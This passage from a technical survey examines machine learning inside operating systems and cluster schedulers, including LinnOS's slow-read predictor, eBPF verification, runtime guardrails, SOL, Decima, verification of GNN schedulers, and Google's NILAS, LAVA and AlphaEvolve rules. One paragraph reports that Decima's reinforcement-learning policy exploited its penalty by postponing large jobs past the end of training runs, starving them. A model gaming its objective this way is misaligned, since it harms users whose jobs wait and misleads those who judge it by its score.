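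Running the network outside the kernel avoids the arithmetic problem but takes longer. *KMLib* (2020), an early library for machine learning in the kernel, was designed for tasks with deadlines so strict that switching to an ordinary program and back could make the tasks fail. Graphics processors are also slow for single decisions. Sodhi, Liargkovas and Kaffes report in *Empowering machine-learning assisted kernel decisions with eBPFML* (2025) that sending data to one takes tens of microseconds. When they ran LinnOS's network on a graphics processor and on a matrix unit built into Intel processors, the graphics processor was slower unless it handled more than 700 requests at once.

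### How LinnOS predicts a slow read

A flash drive maintains itself by moving data around to free space (garbage collection), emptying its write buffer and spreading wear across its chips. A read that arrives during this work may have to wait. Li, Putra and colleagues (2021) give the example of a read that normally takes 100 microseconds but takes 10 milliseconds during garbage collection. The kernel cannot observe this work or infer it reliably from the number of waiting requests.

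The usual remedy is *hedging*. If a read has not finished within a time limit, the program sends the same read to another drive that holds a copy and uses whichever result arrives first. With a limit of 5 milliseconds and a second drive that returns the data in 0.2 milliseconds, the program waits at most about 5.2 milliseconds, however busy the first drive is. But it has to wait out the limit before it sends the second read, and the duplicate reads add to the load on the drives.

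LinnOS, a modified version of Linux, tries to remove the wait by predicting the slow reads:

1. The program marks a read as urgent.
2. The kernel runs a small neural network, which predicts "fast" or "slow".
3. If the prediction is "fast", the kernel sends the read to the drive.
4. If it is "slow", the kernel cancels the read and returns an error code, and the program tries another copy.
5. The program does not mark its attempt at the last copy as urgent, so the kernel always lets that one through.

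The network's inputs are the amount of work now waiting at the drive, the times taken by the last four completed reads or writes, and the amount of work that was waiting when each of those four arrived. If recent requests were slow although little work was waiting, the drive is probably doing internal maintenance. LinnOS splits each number into decimal digits, so 240 microseconds becomes 0, 2, 4, 0. Amounts of work get three digits and times get four, which makes 3 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 31 inputs.

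These inputs feed 256 units, which feed two outputs, one for "fast" and one for "slow". Counting one extra parameter per unit, the network has

(31 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 2 + 2) = 8,706 parameters.

The parameters of LinnOS's neural network take up 68 kilobytes. After training, LinnOS converts them to whole numbers, keeping three decimal places, which reduces accuracy by less than 0.1%. A prediction takes 6 microseconds, or 4 with a second processor core.

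Hao and colleagues also tried smaller and larger networks. The table shows how far each differed from the final design.

| Change to the network | Accuracy (percentage points) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two past requests instead of four, 128 units | 3 to 12 lower | 4 microseconds less |
| Three past requests | 1 to 4 lower | 1 microsecond less |
| One more layer | 1 to 2 higher | 40 microseconds more |
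| Up to ten past requests, three layers of units | 4 to 5 higher | 94 microseconds more |
| Positions on the drive as extra inputs, five layers of 512 units | 8 to 12 higher | 1,670 microseconds more |

The most accurate network would add about 1.7 milliseconds to every urgent read, including the fast ones. Hao and colleagues consider that far too slow for live use.

Training uses a record of one busy hour on each drive. "Slow" has no fixed definition, so a supporting program simulates the effect of many possible thresholds and picks the one that would save the most time. The chosen thresholds ranged from the 72nd to the 98th percentile of read times, depending on the drive and its workload. Earlier attempts to predict a range of times, such as 128 to 256 microseconds, were only 60 to 70% accurate.

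### Two errors with different costs

A *false submit* is a read that the network predicts will be fast but turns out to be slow. A *false revoke* is a read that the kernel cancels even though the drive would have completed it quickly.

In the tests, cancelling a read and trying another copy took about 15 microseconds, including the prediction. A false revoke therefore adds little delay, provided another copy is available. If each drive is slow 5% of the time and the drives are slow independently, both of the other two copies are slow only 0.25% of the time. A false submit leaves the read waiting in the drive, where the kernel can no longer cancel it. In Li and colleagues' example, that would add about 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times the delay from a false revoke.

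Hao and colleagues therefore changed the training score to penalise false submits more heavily. Across their tests, the false-submit rate fell from 1.3–10.8% to 0.7–5.7%, while the false-revoke rate rose to 2.8–9.7%. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, so it would not have shown whether this was an improvement.

False revokes also can't be detected on a running system, because the drive never receives the cancelled read and nobody can measure how long it would have taken. Hao and colleagues counted these errors afterwards, using recordings in which every read had reached the drive. An operator who monitors only false submits could be misled, because a network that predicts "slow" for every read makes almost none.

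### The results in 2020

The main tests of LinnOS replayed recorded traffic from four kinds of Microsoft server on two sets of three flash drives. In hedging at the 95th percentile, a program sends a duplicate request once a read has taken longer than 95% of reads normally do. Compared with this method, LinnOS alone lowered the average read time by 0.3 to 62.3%, and LinnOS combined with hedging lowered it by 9.6 to 79.6%.

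Combining LinnOS with hedging matters most for the slowest requests. LinnOS alone still had long delays above the 99th percentile because of its false submits. With hedging added, read times stayed stable up to the 99.99th percentile. Hedging therefore still supplied much of the protection against the worst delays, and the network mainly reduced how often it was needed.

LinnOS also beat a hand-written rule that used similar information and had taken several weeks to tune. But when the researchers adjusted such rules by hand for particular ten-minute stretches of traffic, the rules sometimes beat LinnOS alone by up to 20% at the 95th percentile. Rules can evidently be good enough for this task, but training a model avoids having to retune rules by hand for every drive and workload.

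A model trained on one hour of data stayed usable for a while, as the best threshold moved by no more than five percentiles over the next 15 hours. Retraining took 15 to 20 minutes on ordinary processors. If a drive becomes slower overall, the old threshold causes more false revokes, which do little harm. A drive becoming faster is more harmful, because reads that now count as slow still pass as fast and false submits increase.

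These results come from the drives and traffic of the time. Hao and colleagues warned that their network could become too slow as drives got faster. A prediction that takes 6 microseconds would add 60% to the time of a 10-microsecond read.

### Machine learning in Linux since then

Kurniawan reworked the whole training process for a successor called Heimdall, using more accurate labels, three stages of noise filtering and a more systematic choice of inputs. Sodhi and colleagues timed Heimdall's predictions over 400,000 requests, using networks with two to four hidden layers. The predictions ran 1.5 to 2.5 times faster on Intel's matrix unit than on the ordinary part of the processor. The speedup could make somewhat larger networks practical, but Linux does not enable the unit for kernel code by default, and mistakes in saving its registers could corrupt data.

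In 2025, the Linux Plumbers Conference announced a session, *ML applications in Linux kernel*, whose agenda still included how the kernel could use machine learning at all and what infrastructure it would need. In February 2026, Dubeyko proposed a library that would keep the model in an ordinary program, where floating-point arithmetic is available. A small piece of kernel code would send data to the model and receive its recommendations.

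The proposal includes gradual fallback, with four modes. In learning mode, the kernel tries the model's recommendations on some operations to see how good they are. In collaboration mode, it uses them for half of all operations. Recommendation mode is for a model that does better than the hand-written algorithm. In emergency mode, when the load is very high or the recommendations are useless, the kernel ignores the model.

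Other kernel developers were unconvinced. In an exchange with Chris Mason (2026), Jan Kara pointed out a possible deadlock in Dubeyko's plan to let a model choose which parts of a file system to clean up. A kernel that is short of memory may need to write data to disk to free some. If the file system first has to wait for an outside program to select where to make room, and that program needs memory to do so, neither can continue. Before any further discussion, Mason wanted extensive data about one kernel component and a working prototype that made better decisions than the existing code. He also thought Dubeyko could get "99%" of what he wanted from a mechanism Linux already has.

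### What the kernel's own checker proves

That mechanism is eBPF, which lets a user load a small program into a running kernel. It is also the basis of sched_ext, the framework for loading CPU schedulers. Because a bad program could crash the machine or expose other users' data, the kernel checks each one before running it. Kernel developers call this checker a verifier. It checks program code, unlike αβ-CROWN and Marabou, which check what a neural network computes.

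*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes how the checker follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the values that each register and memory location could hold. It does this to establish that the program accesses only permitted memory and eventually stops. For example, the checker rejects a program that uses a number between 0 and 255 to pick an entry from a table of 16, since a number such as 200 would reach beyond the table. If the program first tests that the number is below 16, the checker can limit the range to 0 to 15 on the path where the test passes and accept the access.

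These checks do not assess the quality of a program's decisions. A program that answers "fast" to every read could pass, and so could a neural network with random parameters, as long as its code stays within its own memory and eventually stops. Proving that a program stops also does not show that it runs quickly enough for its task.

The restrictions also make neural networks awkward to run. Sodhi and colleagues describe current eBPF programs as limited to simple integer operations and branches. They propose adding matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, but leave open how the checker could calculate a reliable upper limit on its running time, which depends on the matrix sizes and the hardware. eBPF code also runs slower than the same code compiled directly for the processor, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 in 27 small benchmarks by Zheng and Sun (2026). A similar penalty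 would raise LinnOS's 6 microseconds to between 10 and 13.

The checker can also be wrong. Researchers test it with random programs and formally prove parts of it correct, but FOSDEM's *Using Trusted Compilation from Safe Rust to Mitigate Bugs* describes these methods as unlikely to remove every bug in the medium term. eBPF still offers a good deal of protection against crashes and illegal memory access, but bad predictions require a separate safeguard.

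### Six properties to monitor

Neural network verification could prove some facts about LinnOS's network, but not that its predictions are right. The 31 inputs leave out most of what the drive is doing internally, so the same inputs can come before a fast read one time and a slow read another. A network that gives the same answer both times must be wrong once. More broadly, Saxena and colleagues write that proofs about learned policies often need a mathematical model of the surrounding system, which is hard to build for an operating system and only approximates the real one. Even with a proof, someone would have to monitor the running system.

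They propose to do this with *guardrails*, which are run-time checks on a learned component, each paired with an action to take when the check fails. The table lists the six properties they suggest checking.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each input stay close to those in training |
| Stable decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | A congestion controller does not overreact to noisy measurements |
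| Legal outputs | Each decision is possible and permitted | A memory allocator stays within the available memory |
| Decision quality | Decisions give good enough results | A cache policy does better than discarding items at random |
| Overhead | The model saves more time than it uses | A disk predictor speeds up reads by more than its own running time |
| Fairness and liveness | Every task gets a reasonable share and makes progress | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

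Each check is more useful for some components than for others. Checking that outputs are legal matters for file prefetching, where a model might request more data than a program's memory limit allows. LinnOS always passes this check, because both of its possible outputs, "fast" and "slow", are permitted.

Checking whether a model's inputs resemble its training data can give a warning before anyone notices a delay. It can also raise false alarms, since the model may handle unfamiliar inputs well, and it can miss changes that the inputs don't reflect, such as a firmware update that alters how a drive does its internal maintenance.

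Stability is hard to check. Saxena and colleagues suggest running the model on both the actual input and a slightly altered one, then comparing the answers. For LinnOS, this would double the prediction time to about 12 microseconds and test only one altered input, whereas a proof of local robustness covers all of them within a set distance. LinnOS's use of digits also complicates the check. When a recent read time rises from 999 to 1,000 microseconds, the inputs change from 0, 9, 9, 9 to 1, 0, 0, 0, so a tiny change in the drive's behaviour alters all four.

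Decision quality and overhead are closest to what users care about, but assessing either requires comparing the system with and without the model. The kernel can measure how long reads take with LinnOS, but an operator would have to switch the model off for some reads to find out how long they take without it.

### Four actions and the LinnOS example

When a check fails, a guardrail can take one or more of four actions:

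- *Report* records the inputs and the state of the system for engineers to study. It corrects nothing, so it suits early warnings.
- *Replace* switches to a conventional component, the fallback. Most hand-written kernel rules need little history, so they can usually take over at once.
- *Retrain* starts training on newer data. This happens away from the kernel and takes time, and the system must prevent a malicious program from triggering it over and over.
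- *Deprioritise* lowers the priority of some tasks or ends them to free resources. Linux already does something similar when it runs out of memory and kills a program. Saxena and colleagues recommend this only when a fallback is not feasible.

For LinnOS, the fallback could be hedging. Deprioritising could mean slowing the kernel's background task for freeing memory, which competes for the disk. The kernel already has a working guardrail of this kind, since it removes a sched_ext scheduler when tasks stall, a liveness failure.

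A developer would write each guardrail as a short declaration with three parts: a trigger that determines when to check, a rule that should hold, and an action. The trigger can be a timer or a call to a particular kernel function. Software then turns the declaration into a kernel monitor, either an eBPF program or a kernel module. Because monitors often need figures from several parts of the kernel, they share a small store of named values.

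In the paper's worked example, a guardrail protects LinnOS against false submits. LinnOS keeps its current false-submit rate in the shared store, and a timer triggers the guardrail once a second to check that the rate is at most 5%. If it is higher, the guardrail sets "ml_enabled" to false. LinnOS looks up this value before using a prediction, so reads then follow the default behaviour.

Saxena and colleagues plot the moving average of read and write times. The guardrail triggers about halfway through, and afterwards the average is lower than in a run of LinnOS without it. This demonstrates that the guardrail works and that switching the model off helped in that case. But they don't state the size of the gain, and it is hard to judge from a moving average what happened to the slowest requests, which LinnOS was built to prevent.

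Even after the adjusted training, LinnOS's false-submit rate reached 5.7% in one of Hao and colleagues' tests, but the system still did well overall. If both papers calculate the rate in the same way, a 5% limit could switch off a model that was helping. The rule also sets no limit on false revokes, so a network that cancels nearly every request would satisfy it.

The example contains no rule for switching the model back on, although Saxena and colleagues intend a fallback to be temporary. If the model makes no predictions while it is off, the kernel cannot measure a new false-submit rate. To do so, the kernel would have to keep running the model without acting on its predictions, which would use as much processor time as usual.

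### Microsoft's SOL

Microsoft had already built a framework that deals with recovery, called *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022). It was designed for agents, the small management programs that run on every server in Microsoft's Azure cloud and are unrelated to language-model agents. These programs run outside the kernel, typically within tight limits such as 1% of a processor and 200 megabytes of memory. Azure had 77 kinds of agent, and the researchers judged that about a third could benefit from learning on the server itself.

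SOL splits each agent into two loops that run independently. The model loop collects data, updates the model and makes predictions. The action loop uses the predictions to change something on the server. If the server is so busy that the model loop cannot run, the action loop still runs and can choose a safe setting.

One test agent, SmartOverclock, runs processors above their normal speed when this would help customers' programs. Its safeguards work in sequence:

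1. The agent discards measurements that are impossible, such as a count of instructions higher than the processor could execute.
2. Every prediction has an expiry time. If the action loop has received no valid prediction for 5 seconds, it returns the processor to normal speed.
3. The agent compares the benefit of overclocking with what it would have expected at normal speed. If the average over ten rounds is too low, SOL withholds the model's predictions and passes on a default, normal speed. The model keeps learning in the meantime, so it can recover.
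4. A separate check measures how much useful work the processor has been doing over the past 100 seconds. If there has been too little to justify overclocking, the agent restores normal speed, whatever the model predicts.
5. An operator can call a clean-up function at any time, even if the agent has crashed. It stops the agent and restores normal speed.

In one failure test, power use rose by 268% without the safeguards and by 18% with them. This is stronger evidence than the LinnOS graph, because Wang and colleagues report the size of the effect and tested three agents under several kinds of failure. However, SOL's tasks allow more time, since SmartOverclock decides once a second, whereas LinnOS decides before every urgent read.

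SmartMemory, another of the agents, predicts how often it needs to scan each region of memory to find out which data are in use. If it scans a busy region too rarely, the region looks idle, so it scans a random 10% of regions at the maximum rate to estimate what it misses in the others. LinnOS could check its "slow" predictions in a similar way by sending a few of those reads to the drive anyway and timing them. It could send a duplicate of each read to another copy of the data so that the program doesn't have to wait.

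Saxena and colleagues criticise SOL for tying its checks to individual agents. Fairness between tasks, for example, may depend on several models, so no single agent can check it. SOL also leaves developers to write the checking functions. The declarations that Saxena and colleagues propose are shorter, but somebody still has to decide what to measure and where to set the limit. Wang and colleagues consider that effort worthwhile because it makes developers think about failures before they happen.

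### Objections to guardrails

Hand-written rules can also break these properties. Saxena and colleagues give the example "page fault latencies must not exceed 50ms", where a page fault is a pause while the kernel brings data into memory. They acknowledge that current kernels sometimes take hundreds of milliseconds, but they expect people to hold learned policies to a stricter standard, as with driverless cars. That expectation may be realistic, but the stricter standard is a poor criterion for switching to the fallback, because switching gains nothing if the fallback breaks the limit just as often. A better rule would compare the model with the fallback's record on similar work.

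A more serious weakness is that checks on behaviour respond only after something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues call their final check on performance "a lagging indicator" for this reason. One test workload used by Hao and colleagues averaged 13,000 requests a second, about a quarter of them reads. If 10% of those reads were false submits, roughly 325 reads would be slow before the first check. A steady rate of 4% would cause about 130 slow reads every second and never trigger the guardrail. Checking more often shortens the delay but uses more processor time and bases each decision on fewer reads, which makes false alarms more likely.

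Checking a prediction only after it has been used may be acceptable for a disk read, since an error only causes a delay, which hedging can shorten. It would not be acceptable for an index that could lose records. The index's answers have to be checked before they are returned, as a backup filter checks those of a learned Bloom filter.

Guardrails can also interfere with each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, making the system swing back and forth. Suppose one guardrail replaces LinnOS with hedging whenever there are too many false submits, and another restores LinnOS whenever the drives have too many requests waiting. Hedging sends duplicate reads, which lengthen the queues, so the second guardrail switches back to LinnOS. When Hao and colleagues duplicated every read from the start, the average read time was mostly worse than with no protection.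 A minimum time between switches would slow the swings but would not determine which guardrail should take priority. Saxena and colleagues leave the problem to future research.

Developers who add a learned component with a hand-written fallback still have to maintain the fallback. They have to keep the old code, test it when the kernel changes and update its settings. Hedging at the 95th percentile, for example, needs a time limit that matches current read times. A limit chosen for last year's drives might be so long that it prevents few delays, or so short that it sends the new drives too many duplicate reads. The system also needs enough spare capacity for the fallback, which may have to take over when the drives are already busy.

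The old method is less likely to be neglected if it runs all the time, because engineers are then more likely to notice its faults during ordinary operation than in an emergency. Hedging runs all the time in the combined version of LinnOS, and so does the classic algorithm Cubic in the congestion controller Orca, where a neural network only adjusts Cubic at intervals.

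## Job scheduling in computing clusters

A cluster is a group of machines that many users share. Its scheduler decides which job runs next, how much of the cluster it gets and which machines it runs on. Ordinary code can block invalid decisions, such as starting a task before its input exists. But a long series of individually valid decisions can still cause faults, such as leaving one user's job waiting indefinitely.

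### What a cluster scheduler decides

Data-processing systems such as Spark split a job into stages. Each stage consists of tasks that run the same code on different pieces of the data. A stage cannot start until the stages that produce its input have finished. The small job below has two branches that meet in a final stage. It follows an example in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018).

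| Stage | Tasks | Time per task | Needs the output of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 seconds | – |
| B | 90 | 1 second | – |
| C | 1 | Almost none | A and B |

Suppose the cluster can run five tasks at once. A natural rule is to start with the branch with the most work, which is B. Its 90 tasks take 18 seconds. Branch A then takes another 10 seconds while four of the five slots are idle, so the job finishes after 28 seconds. A better scheduler starts A immediately in one slot and gives B the other four. When A finishes after 10 seconds, B has 50 tasks left. Running these in all five slots takes another 10 seconds, so the job finishes after 20 seconds.

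When a cluster has several jobs, the scheduler must also divide the slots among them. One database query that Mao and colleagues ran on 100 gigabytes of data kept getting faster up to 40 parallel tasks, while another gained little beyond 20. Spark's default scheduler serves jobs in order of arrival and gives each one as many slots as its user requested, regardless of how much the extra slots speed it up.

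### How Decima reads the jobs

Decima, which Mao and colleagues presented at a networking conference in 2019, replaces this rule with a neural network. Its input is five numbers for each stage: the tasks remaining, their average duration, the slots now working on the stage, the slots available, and whether the available slots already belong to the job. (Spark's name for a slot is an executor.)

An ordinary neural network needs a fixed number of inputs, but jobs have different numbers of stages, connected in different ways. Decima therefore uses a *graph neural network*, which applies the same small networks at every stage. It starts from the last stages of a job and works backwards, computing a summary e of each stage v:

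e_v = g(Σ f(e_u)) + x_v.

Here x_v is the vector of the stage's own five numbers, the sum runs over the stages u that directly depend on v, and f and g are small neural networks. In the example, the summary of C contains only C's own numbers, while the summaries of A and B also include information about C. A stage's summary can therefore reflect how much work has to follow it. Finding the length of the longest chain of remaining work requires taking a maximum, and Mao and colleagues found that a version without g could not compute it.

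Decima then combines the stage summaries into one summary per job and one for the whole cluster. From these, another small network gives each stage a score q, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(q_v) / Σ exp(q_u), with the sum over all stages u that can start now.

If stage A has a score of 2 and stage B a score of 1, Decima picks A with 73% probability. It also sets an upper limit on the number of slots for the chosen stage's job. It repeats both choices until it has assigned every free slot or no stage is left to start. The model has 12,736 parameters and takes less than 15 milliseconds per decision, while decisions are typically seconds apart.

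### Training and results

Decima learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator of Spark. After each decision, it receives a penalty equal to the time since the previous decision multiplied by the number of unfinished jobs. For example, if three jobs are unfinished over 10 seconds, the penalty is 30. Keeping the total penalty low requires keeping few jobs unfinished, which shortens the average time a job takes to complete.

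This signal is noisy because the penalty rises even after a good decision if several large jobs happen to arrive next. Mao and colleagues therefore replayed each sequence of arrivals several times and compared each run only with other runs of the same sequence. They also started with short sequences and gradually lengthened them, because an untrained scheduler soon builds up a backlog from which it can learn little.

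On a Spark cluster of 25 machines, Decima's average completion time for batches of 20 jobs was 21% lower than that of the best hand-written rule, which the researchers had tuned separately for every experiment. When jobs arrived continuously, Decima's average was 29% lower than that of the only hand-written rule that could keep up with them. In a simulation based on about 20,000 jobs from the Chinese company Alibaba, its average was 32% lower than that of the best competitor.

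These results are from 2018 and 2019, and they depended on the training data. In a test where a job arrived every 45 seconds on average, a Decima model trained on the same arrival rate had an average completion time of 65 seconds, against 91 for the best hand-written rule. A model trained on a less busy cluster, with one arrival every 75 seconds, averaged 105 seconds, which was worse than the rule. Training on a mixture of rates brought the average down to 82 seconds.

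### Requirements for one decision and for many

Speed is only part of what users expect. The table sorts some further requirements by what a check would have to look at.

| Requirement | What the check looks at | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| No task starts before its input exists | The current decision | Remove the illegal choices |
| A task fits the machine's memory | The current decision | Remove the illegal choices |
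| No job waits for ever | The job's waiting time so far | Move the job forward after a time limit |
| Asking for more does not get a job served earlier | What would have happened after an honest request | A proof, or a rule that ignores the request |

Decima uses *masking* to choose stages, which means it removes illegal choices before the scheduler picks one. While A or B is running, C is left out of the sum in the probability formula and cannot be chosen, however high its score. This works even if the network's parameters are random, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. Decima also requires each new limit on slots to exceed the number the job already has, so every decision assigns at least one slot and the loop of decisions must end.

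Masking cannot prevent *starvation*, in which a job never gets its turn. Suppose a cluster can run one job at a time, a one-minute job arrives every minute, and a ten-minute job is waiting. Picking the short job is valid and keeps the average completion time low, but a scheduler that always does so never starts the long job.

When Mao and colleagues trained a scheduling network in runs that ended at a predictable time, it learned to put off large jobs until after the end, because jobs left over at that point carried no penalty. In a cluster where jobs keep arriving, the resulting policy starved some of them indefinitely. The researchers fixed this by ending each run at a random time. This removes an incentive to starve large jobs, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum wait for any particular job.

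An operator has to choose a limit on how long a job may wait, as in the kernel guardrail for tasks that wait more than 100 milliseconds, because no one can tell from a finite record whether a job would have waited forever. In a cluster, ordinary code could move any job to the front of the queue after an hour, regardless of the network's output. This would work unless so many jobs reached the limit together that they had to queue behind one another.

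Strategic requests are harder to detect. If a user exaggerates the size of a job and it runs next, the operator cannot observe when it would have run after an honest request. The requirement that misreporting a job's size not help the user therefore involves comparing the scheduler's output for two inputs, much as monotonicity does for row-count estimates. First-come, first-served scheduling meets this requirement because it ignores job size. Decima's network takes the number and duration of tasks as input, so a user who can influence those numbers might also influence the order.

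### What the verification of Decima found

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, checked whether users could gain from such exaggeration. They call a scheduler *strategy-proof* if users cannot. Their check starts from a snapshot of the cluster in which Decima picks some other user's job. Let D be the total duration of the tasks in one of the dishonest user's stages that could start now, and N their number. The user may replace them with any D′ and N′ for which:

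D ≤ D′ ≤ 20D, N ≤ N′ ≤ 20N and D′/N′ ≥ D/N.

The last condition means the average task must not appear shorter than it is. The property holds if no such exaggeration, in any of these stages, makes Decima pick the dishonest user's job next. Unlike local robustness, this property allows Decima to change its answer as long as the dishonest user doesn't benefit.

Verifying the scheduling network is difficult because passing summaries from stage to stage adds layers. Written out in full, the network had 140 layers, while most verifiers were designed for fewer than 20. With ten jobs in the cluster, it typically had about 11,000 units. If a verifier calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time, the ranges become looser with each layer, until they are too wide to prove anything.

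Wu and colleagues' tool, vegas, also works backwards from the violation to be ruled out. In their toy example, a violation would require one unit to have a value of −1.5 or less, but the permitted inputs keep that unit between −0.1 and 1, so the violation is impossible. With a time limit of one hour per case, adding the backward steps raised the number of cases decided from 26 to 49 out of 66 for five jobs, and from 207 to 226 out of 232 for ten jobs.

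Of the 298 cases, vegas proved the property in 257 and found a counterexample in 20. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, since the 28 undecided cases would bring the total to 305. Each counterexample is a specific exaggeration that gets a job served next. The researchers chose snapshots in which the two leading jobs had similar scores, so exaggeration probably succeeds less often in ordinary use.

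vegas also checked whether exaggerating by up to a factor of 10 could get a job served within the next five decisions when it would otherwise have waited longer. This requires following every sequence of decisions that the exaggeration could cause. In 30 difficult cases with five jobs each, vegas proved in 22 that exaggerating could not do this and found violations in the other 8, taking about 26 minutes per case.

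The same method can test explanations of a network's behaviour. Moving a slot to another job takes Spark two to three seconds, so Decima might be fast because it stays with the same job. Wu and colleagues checked whether Decima always stays with a job for at least two decisions after starting on it, if the job has enough work left. It did in 13 of 30 cases but not in the other 17, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

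Each proof covers one snapshot of the cluster. Wu and colleagues describe how to cover a range of snapshots with the same job structure, but this requires a second copy of the network, and they left that for future work. Five decisions are also far too few to show whether jobs would starve over hours.

Another gap is that the property covers only exaggeration. Decima tends to finish small jobs first, so users seem more likely to benefit from understating a job's size or splitting a large job into several small ones. A scheduler could pass all of these checks and still let users gain an advantage this way.

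### A model that corrects its own predictions

Google's Borg scheduler places virtual machines on servers. It uses the decision trees of Ling and colleagues, described earlier, to predict how long each virtual machine will last, so that it can free whole servers. In Google's data, 88% of virtual machines last less than an hour, but the other 12% use 98% of the resources, so the predictions for them matter most.

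Repeating the prediction while a virtual machine runs can greatly change its expected lifetime. In one example, a new virtual machine has an expected lifetime of 0.2 days. If it is still running after a day, the model predicts another 4 days, and after a week, another 10. A scheduler that relied on the original prediction would continue to treat the server as nearly empty and needlessly place other long-lived machines elsewhere.

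Ling and colleagues built two versions of the scheduler. One, NILAS, places a new virtual machine on a server whose other virtual machines should stop at about the same time or later. It only breaks ties between servers that are equally good by Borg's more important criteria. But each time a virtual machine runs longer than predicted, the server's expected finishing time moves later. NILAS then adds more long-lived virtual machines, so the server might never empty.

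LAVA instead fills the gaps on a nearly full server with virtual machines expected to last about a tenth as long as those already there, so even a large error is unlikely to keep the server busy longer than they would. If a server isn't empty by a set deadline, LAVA reclassifies it as longer-lived. This lets LAVA detect and respond to a wrong prediction without anyone having to know why the model was wrong. LinnOS can't check its predictions this way, because a read it cancelled never runs to show whether it would have been fast.

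NILAS has run in production since early 2024. Across Google's fleet, it increased the share of empty servers by 4 percentage points for one family of virtual machines, and in individual pilots by 2.3 to 9.2 points. One pilot also reduced stranded processor capacity by 3% and stranded memory by 2%. Capacity is *stranded* when it can't be used because the server has run out of another resource. LAVA's results come from simulation, where it gained 6.5 points, compared with 6.1 for NILAS and 5.0 for a Microsoft method that predicts only once. NILAS, the simpler version, therefore achieved most of LAVA's improvement over Microsoft's method.

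Google builds the model into the Borg program itself, which also limits the damage from a bad update because a new model goes through the same tests and gradual rollout as new code. At Cloudflare, the faulty feature file reached the whole network without those steps. Google's engineers rejected separate prediction servers partly because those servers would have run on Borg, so Borg would have depended on machines it was supposed to manage.

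### A scheduling rule written by a language model

Borg also uses a rule from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and revise programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) briefly describes the process. An engineer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate. The language models propose changes to earlier candidates. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results, keeps the best correct ones and repeats the process with those.

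For Borg, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that used past workloads. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the resulting rule, which fits in seven lines of code. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is then:

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory.

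| Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes has the lowest score, because the job would leave it with 2 cores and 72 gigabytes, and much of that memory might be stranded. The two ratios in the formula lower the score for this kind of imbalance. Among balanced machines, those with more room score higher.

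Google first tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across its whole fleet. Google measured that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year. The 0.7% figure isn't directly comparable with the gains from NILAS, which Google measured mainly as an increase in empty servers and for one family of virtual machines.

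Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose this code over deep reinforcement learning, the kind of method Decima uses, because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They do not say how much better it performed. For the lifetime model, Google's engineers similarly accepted only models they could explain, and decision trees offered the best combination of accuracy and explainability.

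### What readable code solves and what it leaves open

An engineer can prove some properties of a formula this short by hand. If a machine's free processor capacity and free memory both double, c and m halve and the ratios between them stay the same, so the score must rise for every job that needs some of both resources. Proving a similar property of a neural network would require a verifier.

An engineer reading the formula can also see that if a job requests no memory, m is zero and the rule divides by zero. Borg may never pass it such a job, but the engineer can add a check. Readable code can still mislead. The published version calls c "cpu_residual", although it is the share that the job would use, not what would be left.

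The placements are valid because Borg first selects the machines that can run the job, and the rule only ranks those. This doesn't depend on the rule being readable, since Decima's masking gives the same protection to a network that nobody can read. The rule compares machines for a single job, so it doesn't decide which job runs first. The rest of the scheduler still has to deal with starvation and strategic requests.

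Language models now write rules for other system components too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for choosing what to drop from a cache, which had previously taken people months. The system also improved the rules Google's Spanner database uses to merge stored files, and the amount of data written to storage for each request fell by 20%. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced in July that outside customers could use the system.

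The search improves only what the evaluator measures, even when the code is clear. If an evaluator counts stranded capacity but not waiting times, a rule that makes some users wait longer can score best. Decima's starvation problem arose in the same way, because the penalty ignored jobs left over at the end of a run. A reviewer might notice unfair treatment in a seven-line formula, but it would be harder to find in a long program whose effects depend on interactions among many jobs.

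Errors in the simulator also carry over to the scheduler. Mao and colleagues found that leaving out the delay for moving slots between jobs would have produced a scheduler that moved them too often. Their finished simulator predicted running times to within 9% on average when jobs shared a cluster. A language model whose code is scored in a faulty simulator would be rewarded for the same mistakes, so Google's measurements after deployment are stronger evidence than its simulations.

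Distribution shift is also a problem for both approaches. AlphaEvolve fitted the Borg rule to Google's workloads and machines, and the rule cannot detect when they have changed. LAVA at least revises its predictions when a virtual machine runs longer than expected. An operator who installs a fixed formula has to keep measuring whether it still does better than the one it replaced.

Code that can change a result, and not just its speed, needs stronger checks. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code that runs a large AI model, tests on random inputs compared each version with the original. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. There may not be enough time for such a review if a system revises its own rules while running. *Autopoiesis* (2026) proposes such a system for serving language models under changing conditions. If new code goes into use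 before anyone has read it, its readability helps engineers find a fault afterwards but does not prevent it.

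## Internet congestion control

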